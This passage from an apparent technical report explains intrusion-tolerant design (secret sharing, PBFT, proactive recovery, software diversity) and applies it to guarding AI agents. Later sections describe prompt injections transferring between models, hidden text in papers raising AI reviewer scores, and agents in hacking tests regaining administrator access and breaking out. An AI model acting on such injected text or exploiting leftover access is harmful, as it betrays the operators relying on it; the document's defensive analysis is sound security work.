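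Secret sharing solves this problem by giving each server a share of the key, so that *k* shares reveal the key but *k* − 1 reveal nothing. With *k* set to *f* + 1, even *f* hostile servers that pool their shares learn nothing. In Adi Shamir's scheme, which Verissimo and colleagues outline, the secret is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis, and each server holds another point on the curve. When *k* is two, the curve is a straight line.

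Suppose the secret is 5 and four servers are to hold it. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and computes 5 + 3*x* for each server, keeping only the remainder after division by 11:

- Server 1 gets 5 + 3 = 8.
- Server 2 gets 5 + 6 = 11, which leaves 0.
- Server 3 gets 5 + 9 = 14, which leaves 3.
- Server 4 gets 5 + 12 = 17, which leaves 6.

Any two servers can recover the secret. From server 1 to server 3, the value goes from 8 to 3 in two steps. That change of −5 counts as 6 in remainders after division by 11, so the slope is 3, and one step back from server 1 gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. Server 1's value alone fixes only one point on the line, so the secret could be 0 with a slope of 8, 1 with a slope of 7, and so on through all eleven possibilities, each equally likely. A real system uses a number far larger than 11 so that nobody can guess the secret by trying every value.

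The basic scheme assumes that servers send their true shares. If server 3 claims to hold 4, combining its share with server 1's gives 10 as the secret, and nothing looks wrong. More robust versions can handle false shares. In this example, comparing all four shares would expose the false one, because it doesn't lie on the same line as the other three.

Threshold cryptography goes further by letting the servers use a key without putting it together. In a threshold signature scheme, each server produces part of a signature, and any *k* parts combine into a valid one. Verissimo and colleagues mention that SET, a payment system from Mastercard and Visa, divided a private key among several independent organisations in this way. They also describe a file store, cAVID, in which the servers jointly hold the key that unlocks each file's own key. When a user asks to read a file, each honest server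 checks that the user is on the access list and then returns a partial decryption. The user combines *f* + 1 of these to get the file's key.

The accounts agent's owner could split the key that authorises payments among four tool brokers, so that at least two must approve each transfer. An attacker who broke into one broker would get a share that is useless on its own. The invoices can't be protected this way, because the model has to read them in full. Castro and Liskov note the same limit for replicated services in general, since a replica usually needs to see data to compute with it.

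### DPASA, a complete system

DPASA combined many of these methods. Engineers built it under the OASIS programme to protect a military information service on which users publish, subscribe to and search for data. Verissimo and colleagues describe a core of four quadrants that performed the same functions, each on a different operating system: SELinux (a security-hardened version of Linux), Solaris, Windows XP and Windows 2000. PBFT likewise needs four replicas to withstand one hostile replica, which here would be a whole quadrant.

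The core also had three zones. Outside traffic first reached the crumple zone, named after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. The service ran in the operations zone, and an executive zone handled management and intrusion detection. Each computer's network adapter had a built-in firewall that filtered traffic and set up encrypted links to the machines the computer was supposed to communicate with. An intruder who took over a machine in one crumple zone would still have had to get past these firewalls to reach the service, then do the same in another quadrant running a different operating system, before they could outvote the uncompromised quadrants.

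The choice of operating systems was a compromise. Windows XP and Windows 2000 share a lot of code, so a single flaw could have let an attacker take over two quadrants, one more than the design could tolerate.

### Is it worth the cost?

Slow performance is weak support for the common complaint that these systems require too many resources and that hardly anyone uses them outside blockchains. Castro and Liskov used their PBFT protocol to build a file service on four workstations, then ran a standard test that imitates software development. Their service took 64.5 seconds, 3% longer than the 62.5 seconds an ordinary file system took. The comparison favors PBFT, because the ordinary system wrote changes to disk before replying, while theirs relied on its copies. Their service was 26% slower than an unreplicated version of itself. A request that did no work took 3.35 milliseconds with replication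 and 0.82 without it. All of these runs were free of faults, and the researchers had not yet written the code to replace a failed primary.

Protecting secrecy takes more time. In Yin and colleagues' prototype, threshold signatures raised the delay for a small request to about 18 milliseconds on 2003 hardware. A language model often takes seconds to choose a tool call, so an agent's owner would hardly notice either delay.

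The bigger expense is machines and people. Each replica needs its own computer, operating system and maintenance. To make failures independent, Castro and Liskov recommend that each also have its own administrator, administrator password and implementation of the service. Yin and colleagues named the number of replicas and the loss of secrecy as two barriers to wider use. Verissimo and colleagues found that builders of intrusion-tolerant systems had rarely used threshold cryptography, and that only one confidential storage system relied on secret sharing, probably because it was slow.

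The idea caught on in blockchains. A summary on a computer science blog, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), calls Castro and Liskov's paper the grandfather of most such protocols, including LibraBFT, which was designed for a blockchain. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) discusses blockchains that a known group of organisations runs together. The idea probably caught on there because organisations such as banks that share a ledger already have their own machines, their own administrators and reasons not to trust one another. A single company has to create that separation and pay for it.

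The complaint is therefore fair for large applications inside one organisation, but weaker for small components that much depends on. CRUTIAL, an architecture for protecting power grids, replicates only the switches that filter traffic between local networks. An agent's owner could similarly replicate the supplier register and the tool broker, which are small programs, and run a single copy of the mail reader and the harness.

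### What a replicated component has to be like

Voting can mask a hostile copy only if the component is deterministic, its outputs are comparable, no more than *f* copies are hostile at once, and the copies fail independently.

Ordinary programs break the first condition more often than their programmers realise. A file server records when each file last changed, and four servers with four clocks will record four different times. In PBFT, the primary proposes a time and the others check that it is reasonable, or the replicas each propose one and take the middle value. Cachin and colleagues designed a protocol called Sieve for programs that nobody can modify and that diverge occasionally. Every replica carries out a request provisionally, and Sieve then compares the results. If a few differ, Sieve discards those results, and if too many differ, it drops the request. The software that runs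 a language model usually picks words partly at random, so Sieve might drop many of an agent's requests. A tool broker or supplier register can meet the first condition with little effort.

Determinism is also harder to achieve when the replicas run different software. Two file servers from different makers may both be correct and still give the same file different internal names. Engineers then have to wrap each server in software that translates its answers into a common form.

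Some outputs are harder to compare than others. Two payment requests are easy to compare because the account, amount and currency either match or don't, but two emails to the same supplier may both be acceptable without sharing a sentence. An operator can avoid this problem by comparing only the structured part of each tool call and ignoring the model's explanation of it.

The limit of *f* hostile replicas applies at any one moment, but if nobody repairs compromised replicas, the limit has to cover every one compromised over the system's whole life. An attacker with years to work on an online bank may take over one machine a year, so designers add scheduled repair.

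Independence is the hardest condition to meet, and researchers have often left it out of their own prototypes. Yin and colleagues wrote only one version of their libraries and ran the same version of the application on every machine, which they said would be unsuitable for real use. Castro and Liskov did see some benefit from identical copies, because their file service kept working correctly when it hit an unpredictable bug. But they acknowledge that replication cannot mask an error that occurs in every copy. A company that runs four identical copies of its register under one administrator password is well protected against a failed disk, but anyone who steals that password controls all four.

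## Why repair components that show no sign of compromise?

A supplier register on four machines gives correct answers as long as an attacker controls no more than one of them. If breaking into each machine takes six months, the attacker controls two after a year, and the tool broker will accept a false answer if two machines return it. Using seven machines, which can withstand two intrusions, would only delay the failure by six months.

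If the company repaired a machine only after someone noticed an intruder, it would miss intruders who avoid detection. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, point out that a compromised replica may behave properly until the attacker controls enough others to break the service. They therefore use proactive recovery, which restores every replica on a schedule, whether or not anything looks wrong.

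### Exhaustion-safety

*On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Sousa, Neves and colleagues, 2006) defines the problem formally. It describes each run of a system by how long the run lasts, *T*<sub>exec</sub>, and how long a chosen assumption takes to fail, *T*<sub>exh</sub>. Here the assumption is that at most *f* replicas are compromised at once. A system is exhaustion-safe if *T*<sub>exec</sub> is shorter than *T*<sub>exh</sub> in every possible run. A system without this property may still work correctly all its life, perhaps because no one ever attacks it, but its designers cannot guarantee that it will.

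A purely asynchronous system, in which messages, computations and clocks can be arbitrarily slow, cannot be exhaustion-safe if an attacker can always break the assumption within some fixed time. Suppose the attacker can always take two of the four machines within a year. An asynchronous system has no upper limit on how long it runs, so some possible runs last longer than a year.

Designers had often preferred asynchronous systems for security, because an attacker cannot make them give wrong answers merely by delaying messages. PBFT has this advantage, but a fixed *f* still assumes that the work will end before an attacker has taken more than *f* replicas. Sousa and colleagues explain that this assumption rarely caused trouble when engineers worried only about accidents, because accidents happen at random and engineers can estimate how many to expect. An attacker can deliberately slow the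 system down so that the work takes longer than the estimate allowed for.

Scheduled repair does not solve the problem if the attacker can reach the clock that the schedule depends on. The attacker can slow a compromised replica's clock to delay its next repair. When Verissimo and colleagues simulated an attacker slowing clocks by a factor of 1,000, more than *f* replicas were compromised for 80% of the time. This attack takes little effort, and it is hard to notice because a program that checks for delays may use the same clock.

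One remedy is to give each machine a small trusted component, with its own reliable timing, that starts and carries out the repairs. It can be a separate circuit board or a protected layer beneath the operating system. The rest of the machine can remain asynchronous and open to attack. In simulations with this component in place, slowing the other clocks had no effect, and only the speed of the break-ins mattered.

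The interval between repairs plus the time a repair takes must be shorter than the least time an attacker needs to compromise *f* + 1 replicas, a condition an engineer can check. If machines start their repairs at slightly different moments, that lag must be added to the total. If repairs are weekly and take two hours, an intruder who gets in at the worst moment keeps a machine for seven days and two hours. With *f* = 1, compromising two machines must always take longer than that.

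The proof also assumes that repair leaves a machine clean, and that an attacker who controls some machines finds it no easier to compromise others. The second assumption is doubtful because attackers learn from their first success.

### One repair, step by step

Castro and Liskov added proactive recovery to a revised version of PBFT. A repair goes as follows:

1. A watchdog timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small monitoring program in read-only memory. Nobody can change the timer without physical access to the machine.
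2. The monitor saves the replica's data and reboots the machine from a write-protected disk, which removes any program the intruder installed. It keeps the data because the replica may well be healthy, and wiping a healthy replica could use up the one fault that a group of four can tolerate.
3. The replica replaces the keys that authenticate messages sent to it, since an intruder may have copied them. A separate security chip signs the announcement with a private key that never leaves the chip, and adds a counter value so that nobody can replay an old announcement.
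4. The replica asks the others how far they have got in the numbered sequence of requests. It uses their replies to set an upper limit and discards any of its own entries above it, which an intruder might have planted.
5. It sends the group a recovery request, which the replicas put in order like any other request. When the others carry it out, they change their keys too. They reject a second recovery request that comes too soon, so a hostile replica cannot keep them busy with repairs.
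6. It compares digests of its data with those of its peers, working down from a digest of everything to digests of single pages of 4 kilobytes. It then fetches only the pages that are corrupt or out of date.

The system staggers repairs so that no more than *f* replicas are recovering at once. In tests with a replicated file service, a repair took at most 43 seconds when the file system held about 200 megabytes, mostly for the reboot. With one gigabyte it took 144 seconds, mostly for checking and fetching data. An attacker had about 4 minutes to compromise two replicas in the first case and 10.5 minutes in the second. Castro and Liskov simulated the reboots and the special hardware in software, so these times are estimates for a real installation.

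An attacker can still flood the network to slow repairs. The replicas can time one another's repairs and alert an administrator when a repair takes too long.

A reboot also doesn't protect secrets that an intruder has already read. The owner can replace most keys, but some secrets must last for years. Verissimo and colleagues describe proactive secret sharing, in which servers renew their shares without changing the secret. In the earlier example, four servers held the shares 8, 0, 3 and 6 of the secret 5, each calculated as the remainder of 5 + 3*x* after division by 11. To renew them, the servers add a random line through zero, such as 4*x*, and delete the old shares. The new shares are 1, 8, 4 and 0, and any two of them still give 5. An attacker who stole server 1's old share (8) and then server 3's new one (4) would wrongly calculate the secret as 10. To learn the secret, the attacker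 must steal two shares between the same two renewals.

### How often is often enough?

Suppose an attacker compromises each of the register's four machines after 30 days on average, independently and at a constant rate. The chance that a machine is compromised within *t* days is then 1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/30</sup>, which is 63% for 30 days and 3.3% for one day. The register fails when two machines are compromised at the same time.

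| Repair schedule | Chance of failure within 30 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | practically 100% |
| All four machines daily | 17% | 90% |
| All four machines hourly | 0.8% | 10% |

Shorter intervals help because both break-ins have to happen between the same two repairs. If the company halves the interval, the chance of both happening in any one interval falls to about a quarter of what it was, but there are twice as many intervals, so the total risk falls by about half. To cut the yearly risk to 1%, the company would have to repair the machines about every six minutes.

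The calculation assumes that repairs take no time and always succeed. It also assumes that all four machines are repaired together, which would interrupt the service in practice, although staggering the repairs would barely change the percentages. More seriously, it assumes that break-ins don't get faster on average as the attacker gains experience, and that breaking into one machine doesn't help with the next. If the machines share a flaw, an attacker who finds it can take all four within minutes, and even the hourly repair schedule offers little protection.

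### Spare machines and repair on suspicion

Four replicas can keep their answers correct during repairs, but they may temporarily stop processing requests. If one replica is rebooting and a compromised one does not participate, only two are left, and PBFT needs three to make a decision. Requests then wait until the reboot finishes.

Extra replicas prevent the interruption. If up to *k* replicas may be offline for repair, the system has to proceed after hearing from *n* − *f* − *k* of them. Two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* − 2*k* members. As in the earlier derivation, this overlap must be larger than *f*, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 2*k* + 1. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues give the same formula in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*. Tolerating one hostile replica while another is under repair takes six machines instead of four.

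Replicas can also trigger one another's repair, which is called reactive recovery. A replica can report that another is definitely faulty, for example because it sent a message without a valid signature, or that it only seems faulty, perhaps because it has stopped responding. If *f* + 1 replicas report definite faults, repair starts at once. If some of the *f* + 1 reports are only suspicions, the suspect may be a healthy machine on a slow connection, so its repair waits for a reserved slot when few other replicas are offline. The *f* + 1 threshold prevents hostile replicas from forcing a repair by themselves.

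Sousa and colleagues tested this on a replicated firewall for power grids. Because its trusted components vote on which messages to let through, the firewall needs only 2*f* + *k* + 1 replicas, or four in the test. One replica began flooding the protected network 50 seconds into a run. With scheduled repair alone, legitimate traffic fell to about half its normal rate at worst, and the attack continued until the replica's scheduled repair at 300 seconds. With reactive recovery, legitimate traffic dropped by about a quarter for one second.

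The reserved slots lengthen the schedule even when nobody uses them. A repair took up to 146 seconds, almost all of it spent copying a clean disk image and starting it. Four repairs in a row would take about 10 minutes, and the reserved slots doubled this to 20. Including the last repair, an attacker had 22.5 minutes to compromise two replicas. Reactive recovery works well against noisy attacks like this flood, but the longer schedule gives a quiet intruder more time.

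### Rotating servers

Self-Cleansing Intrusion Tolerance (SCIT) applies scheduled repair to servers that do not vote. A controller keeps more virtual servers than the service needs. It regularly takes one offline, discards it, starts a clean copy from a stored image, and later puts that copy into service. It does this to limit exposure time, which is how long any one server is reachable from outside.

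Suppose a company has five servers and cleaning one takes two minutes. If the controller is always cleaning one server, each is online and exposed to attack for eight minutes at a time. If it cleans two at once, the exposure time falls to three minutes, but only three servers are left to handle visitors.

SCIT needs no agreement protocol, so it is simpler and cheaper than PBFT with recovery. But it does not mask faults, and a compromised server can give false answers or leak data until its turn ends. Three minutes may be long enough to copy a customer list. Rotation also cannot clean a database that all the servers share. The method therefore suits servers that hold little data of their own, such as those that deliver public web pages.

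### When the intruder comes straight back

A repaired machine usually still has the same flaw. If an attacker's program needs ten seconds to find the machine and break in again, hourly repair keeps the machine clean only about 0.3% of the time. Castro and Liskov acknowledge that, without further measures, their method helps only against attacks that take longer than the time between repairs, and against certain software bugs.

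An intruder may also leave behind a way to return. In OpenAI's hacking tests, agents regained administrator access with key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage. A full repair would have required replacing those keys and checking the stored data as well as the software.

Changing the machine at each repair can slow a returning attacker. Many attacks on ordinary software depend on where a program's code and data sit in memory. Verissimo and colleagues suggest moving them to random locations at each recovery, so that what the attacker learned before is no longer useful. Castro and Liskov note that such techniques are fairly weak alone but can be very effective when combined with recovery, because the attacker has only a limited time to defeat each new version. Sousa and colleagues' firewall starts each repaired replica from a randomly chosen disk image, and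 the images have different passwords and kernel versions.

These changes help only if the attack depends on something that changed. An intruder with a valid password can still log in after the memory layout changes, and changing the password does not stop one who exploits a mistake in the program's logic. If the system draws its images from a small pool, an attacker who has broken into one can also wait for it to return.

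Language models are close to the worst case for scheduled repair. Restarting an agent loads the same model, and a prompt that worked before will probably work again, as Anthropic's phishing prompt did in 24 of 25 runs. The attack takes only as long as the agent needs to read an email. Rearranging the host's memory doesn't change how the model responds to that email, and a restart reloads any attacker's text saved in the agent's own notes. Scheduled repair makes more sense for the ordinary software around the model. The company can rebuild the harness and its host every night from a clean image, and issue bank tokens that expire after an hour so a thief can't use a stolen one for long.

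### Deciding when to repair

Fixed schedules waste effort on healthy machines and can leave compromised ones unrepaired until their turn. Intrusion detectors could help, but they raise alerts about harmless activity and miss some attacks. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) lists SCIT among several designs that could use detector feedback to time their repairs but do not specify how.

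Hammar and Stadler (2024), in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control*, treated the decision to repair as the old factory management problem of when to replace a machine whose wear nobody can see directly. In their design, each replica has a controller in a protected part of its computer. The controller counts alerts and keeps updating its estimate of the probability that the replica is compromised.

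Suppose the estimate is 10%, and a burst of alerts occurs in 60% of the minutes when a replica is compromised and in 10% of the minutes when it is healthy. After one burst, the estimate rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%. After a second, it reaches 80%. (This ignores the small chance of a new intrusion in between.)

Hammar and Stadler proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best policy is to repair a replica when the estimated probability that it is compromised passes a threshold. The threshold balances the harm from a compromised replica against the drawbacks of a needless repair. If replicas are also repaired on a fixed schedule, the threshold rises as the next repair approaches, because waiting then does less harm. A second controller, for the whole system, collects the estimates and adds machines when too few are likely to be healthy.

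The researchers tested the design on 13 physical servers with ten types of intrusion, including attacks on weak passwords and known software flaws. They report better availability and lower operating costs than earlier intrusion-tolerant systems. However, their model assumes that when one replica is compromised, the others are no more likely to be compromised.

*Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a healthy replica has a 5% chance of failing in each time step, and each failed replica linked to it adds another 5 percentage points. In the test system, two replicas are linked if they run the same software version. The controllers, which the paper calls agents, are small programs rather than language models.

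These links make the calculation much harder, because the best decision for one replica depends on all the others. Ten replicas can be repaired in 1,024 different combinations, and 50 replicas in more than a quadrillion. Hammar and Li start from a simple rule of repairing any replica whose estimated probability of compromise exceeds 90%. The controllers then decide in turn. Each one simulates the next few steps with and without a repair of its own replica, assuming that later controllers will follow the simple rule, and picks the option that does better. With ten replicas, this means evaluating only 20 options instead of 1,024. In a faster version, the controllers all decide at once, and each predicts the decisions of those earlier in the order.

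On a test system with ten replicas and 30-second steps, the turn-taking version began repairing a failed replica after 1.3 steps on average, or about 40 seconds. A schedule that repaired each replica every 20 steps took 15.1 steps, or about seven and a half minutes. Such a slow schedule is easy to beat, so a fairer measure is the total penalty, which also counts needless repairs and lost service. The method reduced this penalty by up to 45% compared with fixed schedules.

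The faster version depends on each controller predicting well what the others will do. In one simulation with 70 replicas, where coordination was especially important, the controllers predicted that the others would follow the simple rule, and the resulting cost was 43% higher than if every controller had actually followed it. With predictions from a neural network trained to imitate the turn-taking version, the cost fell below that of the simple rule.

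Both methods estimate how likely it is that a replica is compromised, using alerts that the researchers recorded during staged attacks or failures. If an intruder triggers fewer alerts than those attacks or failures did, the compromised replica will look healthy, and each minute without alerts will lower the estimate further. Hammar and Stadler allow for a maximum time between repairs, however low the estimate is. An operator who expects skilled attackers should set that limit without relying on the detectors.

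## Do different copies fail independently?

Identical copies share their flaws, so designers try to make the copies different. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Common-mode failure can still occur, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent copies fail together.

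### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of N-version programming. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

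Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The common faults turned up at both universities, so shared teachers alone do not explain them. Some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that different people may go wrong in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

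Voting would still have cut the failure rate about nineteenfold. The published counts imply that at least two of three programs picked at random from the 27 would fail together in about 37 cases per million, while a single program failed in about 700 per million on average. If the programs had failed independently, the voting figure would have been only about one per million. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result comes from one small program and may not extend to others.

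### Flaws that operating systems share

Evidence from operating systems concerns security flaws rather than accidental errors. In *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) examined 2,270 flaws that a US government database had recorded in 11 server operating systems between 1994 and 2011. They then excluded flaws in optional applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit over the network, leaving those that matter on a stripped-down server in a locked room.

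On that narrower list, 21 of the 55 possible pairs of systems shared no flaws. The number of flaws a pair shared depended mostly on whether the two systems came from the same family. Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 shared 85 flaws, and OpenBSD and FreeBSD shared 33, while Debian (a version of Linux) and Windows Server 2003 shared one. Only seven flaws affected four or more systems.

Suppose the company runs its four copies of the supplier register on OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows Server 2003. Adding up the counts for each pair of systems gives at most 12 flaws in 18 years that could each have let an attacker into two of the machines.

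These counts could overstate or understate the real overlap between systems. A flaw that two systems share may still need a different attack program for each. But different operating systems often run the same applications, and Garcia and colleagues mention a flaw in name-server software that affected five systems. Their data also ends in 2011. Even if systems share no flaws, an attacker can look for a separate flaw in each, and AI now makes that easier, as the break-out from OpenAI's tests suggests.

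### Hard inputs make failures coincide

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why separate teams do not produce independent failures. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it. Two versions chosen separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives the probability that two versions fail together:

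E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the rate of joint failure if versions fail independently. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the rest cause no failures. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

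Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how group size affects reliability. In one example, an average version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of all versions to fail. A majority vote of five reduces failures about a hundredfold, whereas independence would predict a reduction of more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent. When an input causes more than half of all versions to fail, adding versions to the vote makes a wrong majority more likely.

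This analysis assumes that inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose one input in a thousand defeats 90% of versions and the others defeat none. A single version would fail on only 0.09% of ordinary customers' requests. An attacker who knows the bad input would send nothing else, and would defeat one version 90% of the time and a majority vote of three 97% of the time. Security therefore depends on the highest θ that an attacker can find, and the average θ is a poor guide to it. Anthropic's phishing prompt, which worked in 24 of 25 runs, is an input of this kind. Against a majority vote of three copies of the same model, with each run independent, it would have succeeded more than 99% of the time.

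Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same mathematics to two different intrusion detectors, A and B. Each detector has its own θ, the probability that it misses a given attack. If *Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the averages, then

P(both miss) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

The covariance measures how far the two detectors have trouble with the same attacks. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two defences with different weak spots can fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. A misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second, and B does the reverse. Each misses 30% overall, but only 5% of attacks get past both, compared with the 9% that independence predicts. If both had the same weak spot, 13% would get through. A designer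 who picks the two detectors with the best average scores might therefore end up with a worse pair. An attacker can also change the mix of attacks, so Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring each defence separately against each kind.

### Three voters with a shared weakness

Suppose three agents vote on each payment, and each has a 5% chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, an attacker controls at least two agents with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

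Now suppose that 30% of compromises come from a cause that affects all three agents at once, such as a poisoned document that all of them read. This shared cause occurs 1.5% of the time. Each agent also has a 3.5% chance of being compromised independently, which gives the attacker a majority in roughly another 0.4% of cases. The total is about 1.9%, more than two and a half times the risk with independent agents.

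| Number of voters | Attacker wins if compromises are independent | If 30% share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.5% |

After the first few voters, almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Extra voters cannot reduce that risk, so a company with five agents would gain more by finding out what they have in common than by adding four more.

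### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This excludes the many questions on which two good models agree because both are right. The data came from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions.

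On the smaller leaderboard, every question had three wrong options, so random errors would coincide a third of the time. The models' errors coincided 60% of the time. On the larger one, they coincided 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture had modestly more errors in common. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

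More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer. An operator who chooses more accurate models as voters is therefore likely to get voters that make more similar errors.

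Later studies show how much this correlation weakens voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

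*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, a task where people often average several guesses. If the errors in each pair of guesses have correlation *r*, then *N* guesses are worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.59, so 30 guesses are worth about 1.65 independent ones. For repeated guesses by the same model, it was 0.91, so asking one model 30 times is worth about 1.1 independent guesses.

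Choosing models for diversity helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for measured diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups produced fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks, but usually by a small margin. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the reduction was just under one wrong answer per 100 questions. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without a majority answer. That could be a good trade for payments, since a clerk can review the cases where the models disagree.

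### One injection, several models

Exam questions measure the mistakes models make when nobody is trying to mislead them, whereas a prompt injection is a deliberate attempt to cause a mistake. How well an injection transfers to other models depends heavily on which model the attacker started with.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people attacked agents built on many models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Injections that had worked on GPT-5 worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. These models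 have since been replaced, but the pattern means attackers can develop an attack against the most robust model available and then use it on other models.

*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) reports a similar pattern for instructions hidden in scientific papers to influence AI reviewers. Text tuned against GPT-5 raised the scores given by GPT-5 and models from two other companies by 2.2 to 2.7 points, but text tuned against the weaker DeepSeek-Chat raised GPT-5's scores by only 0.15 points.

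The best evidence for mixing models comes from a different sort of attack, in which a program searches for a string that makes a particular model misbehave. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings optimised against a small Qwen model. They worked about 25 to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but no more than 7.7% of the time on other companies' models, with the highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Mixing models from different companies therefore protects well against strings that exploit one model's quirks, but much less against well-written text that works on almost any model.

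The asymmetry also affects how to combine the votes. Suppose 1% of attacks fool a strong model and 10% fool each of two weaker ones, and half of the attacks that fool one weaker model also fool the other. The two weaker models would then outvote the strong one on up to 5% of attacks, so a majority vote would let through several times as many attacks as the strong model alone. Requiring all three models to approve a payment would let through at most 1% of attacks, but it would also hold up more legitimate payments.

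### Validators that obey the protocol and are still wrong

Byzantine protocols such as PBFT assume that a replica that follows the protocol also computes the right answer. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that a language model can follow the protocol and still be wrong. In its example, several AI validators check a request to give a software account write access to a company's live systems. Every validator proves its identity, examines the same evidence, signs one vote and replies in time. Enough of them approve the request for it to pass, but granting the access breaks a security boundary. The protocol detects no fault because no validator lied or sent conflicting messages.

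He and Yu call such a mistake an epistemic fault and work out how many validators a system needs to withstand it. Suppose there are *N* validators, of which *f* may be hostile in the ordinary Byzantine sense. At most *e* of the others wrongly approve any one bad request, and at most *u* of them fail to approve a good one. The number of approvals required, *q*, must meet three conditions:

- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that hostile and mistaken validators together cannot approve a bad request.
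- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting requests cannot both pass.
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a good request can still pass if the hostile validators refuse to vote.

With *f* = 1 and no mistakes, this gives the usual four validators, three of which must approve. If two other validators could wrongly approve a bad request and one could fail to approve a good one, the system needs six validators and four approvals.

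But if all the validators run the same model and read the same poisoned document, every validator that isn't hostile may approve the bad request. Then *f* + *e* equals *N*, and the first condition would require more approvals than there are validators. Each added copy raises both *N* and *e* by one, so the problem remains. He and Yu also generalize the limit in the three-voter example, proving that if a shared cause can fool enough validators to pass a request, the risk is at least the probability of that cause.

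The hard part is finding *e*. He and Yu propose testing the whole group on cases with known answers and setting a limit that holds with a chosen level of confidence. Correlations between pairs of validators are not enough, because two groups with the same pairwise correlations can differ greatly in how often nearly all their members fail together. An average over ordinary cases is also not enough if an attacker can pick the rare ones. He and Yu suggest that a test result should typically expire after 30 days, or immediately if a model or its tools change. Many operators would find that a lot of work when their validators already agree on most answers.

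### What diversity can an operator buy?

Varying the prompts or random settings of one model is the easiest option, and probably the least useful. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which such changes did not make one model's outputs much more varied. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the prompts or the programming language.

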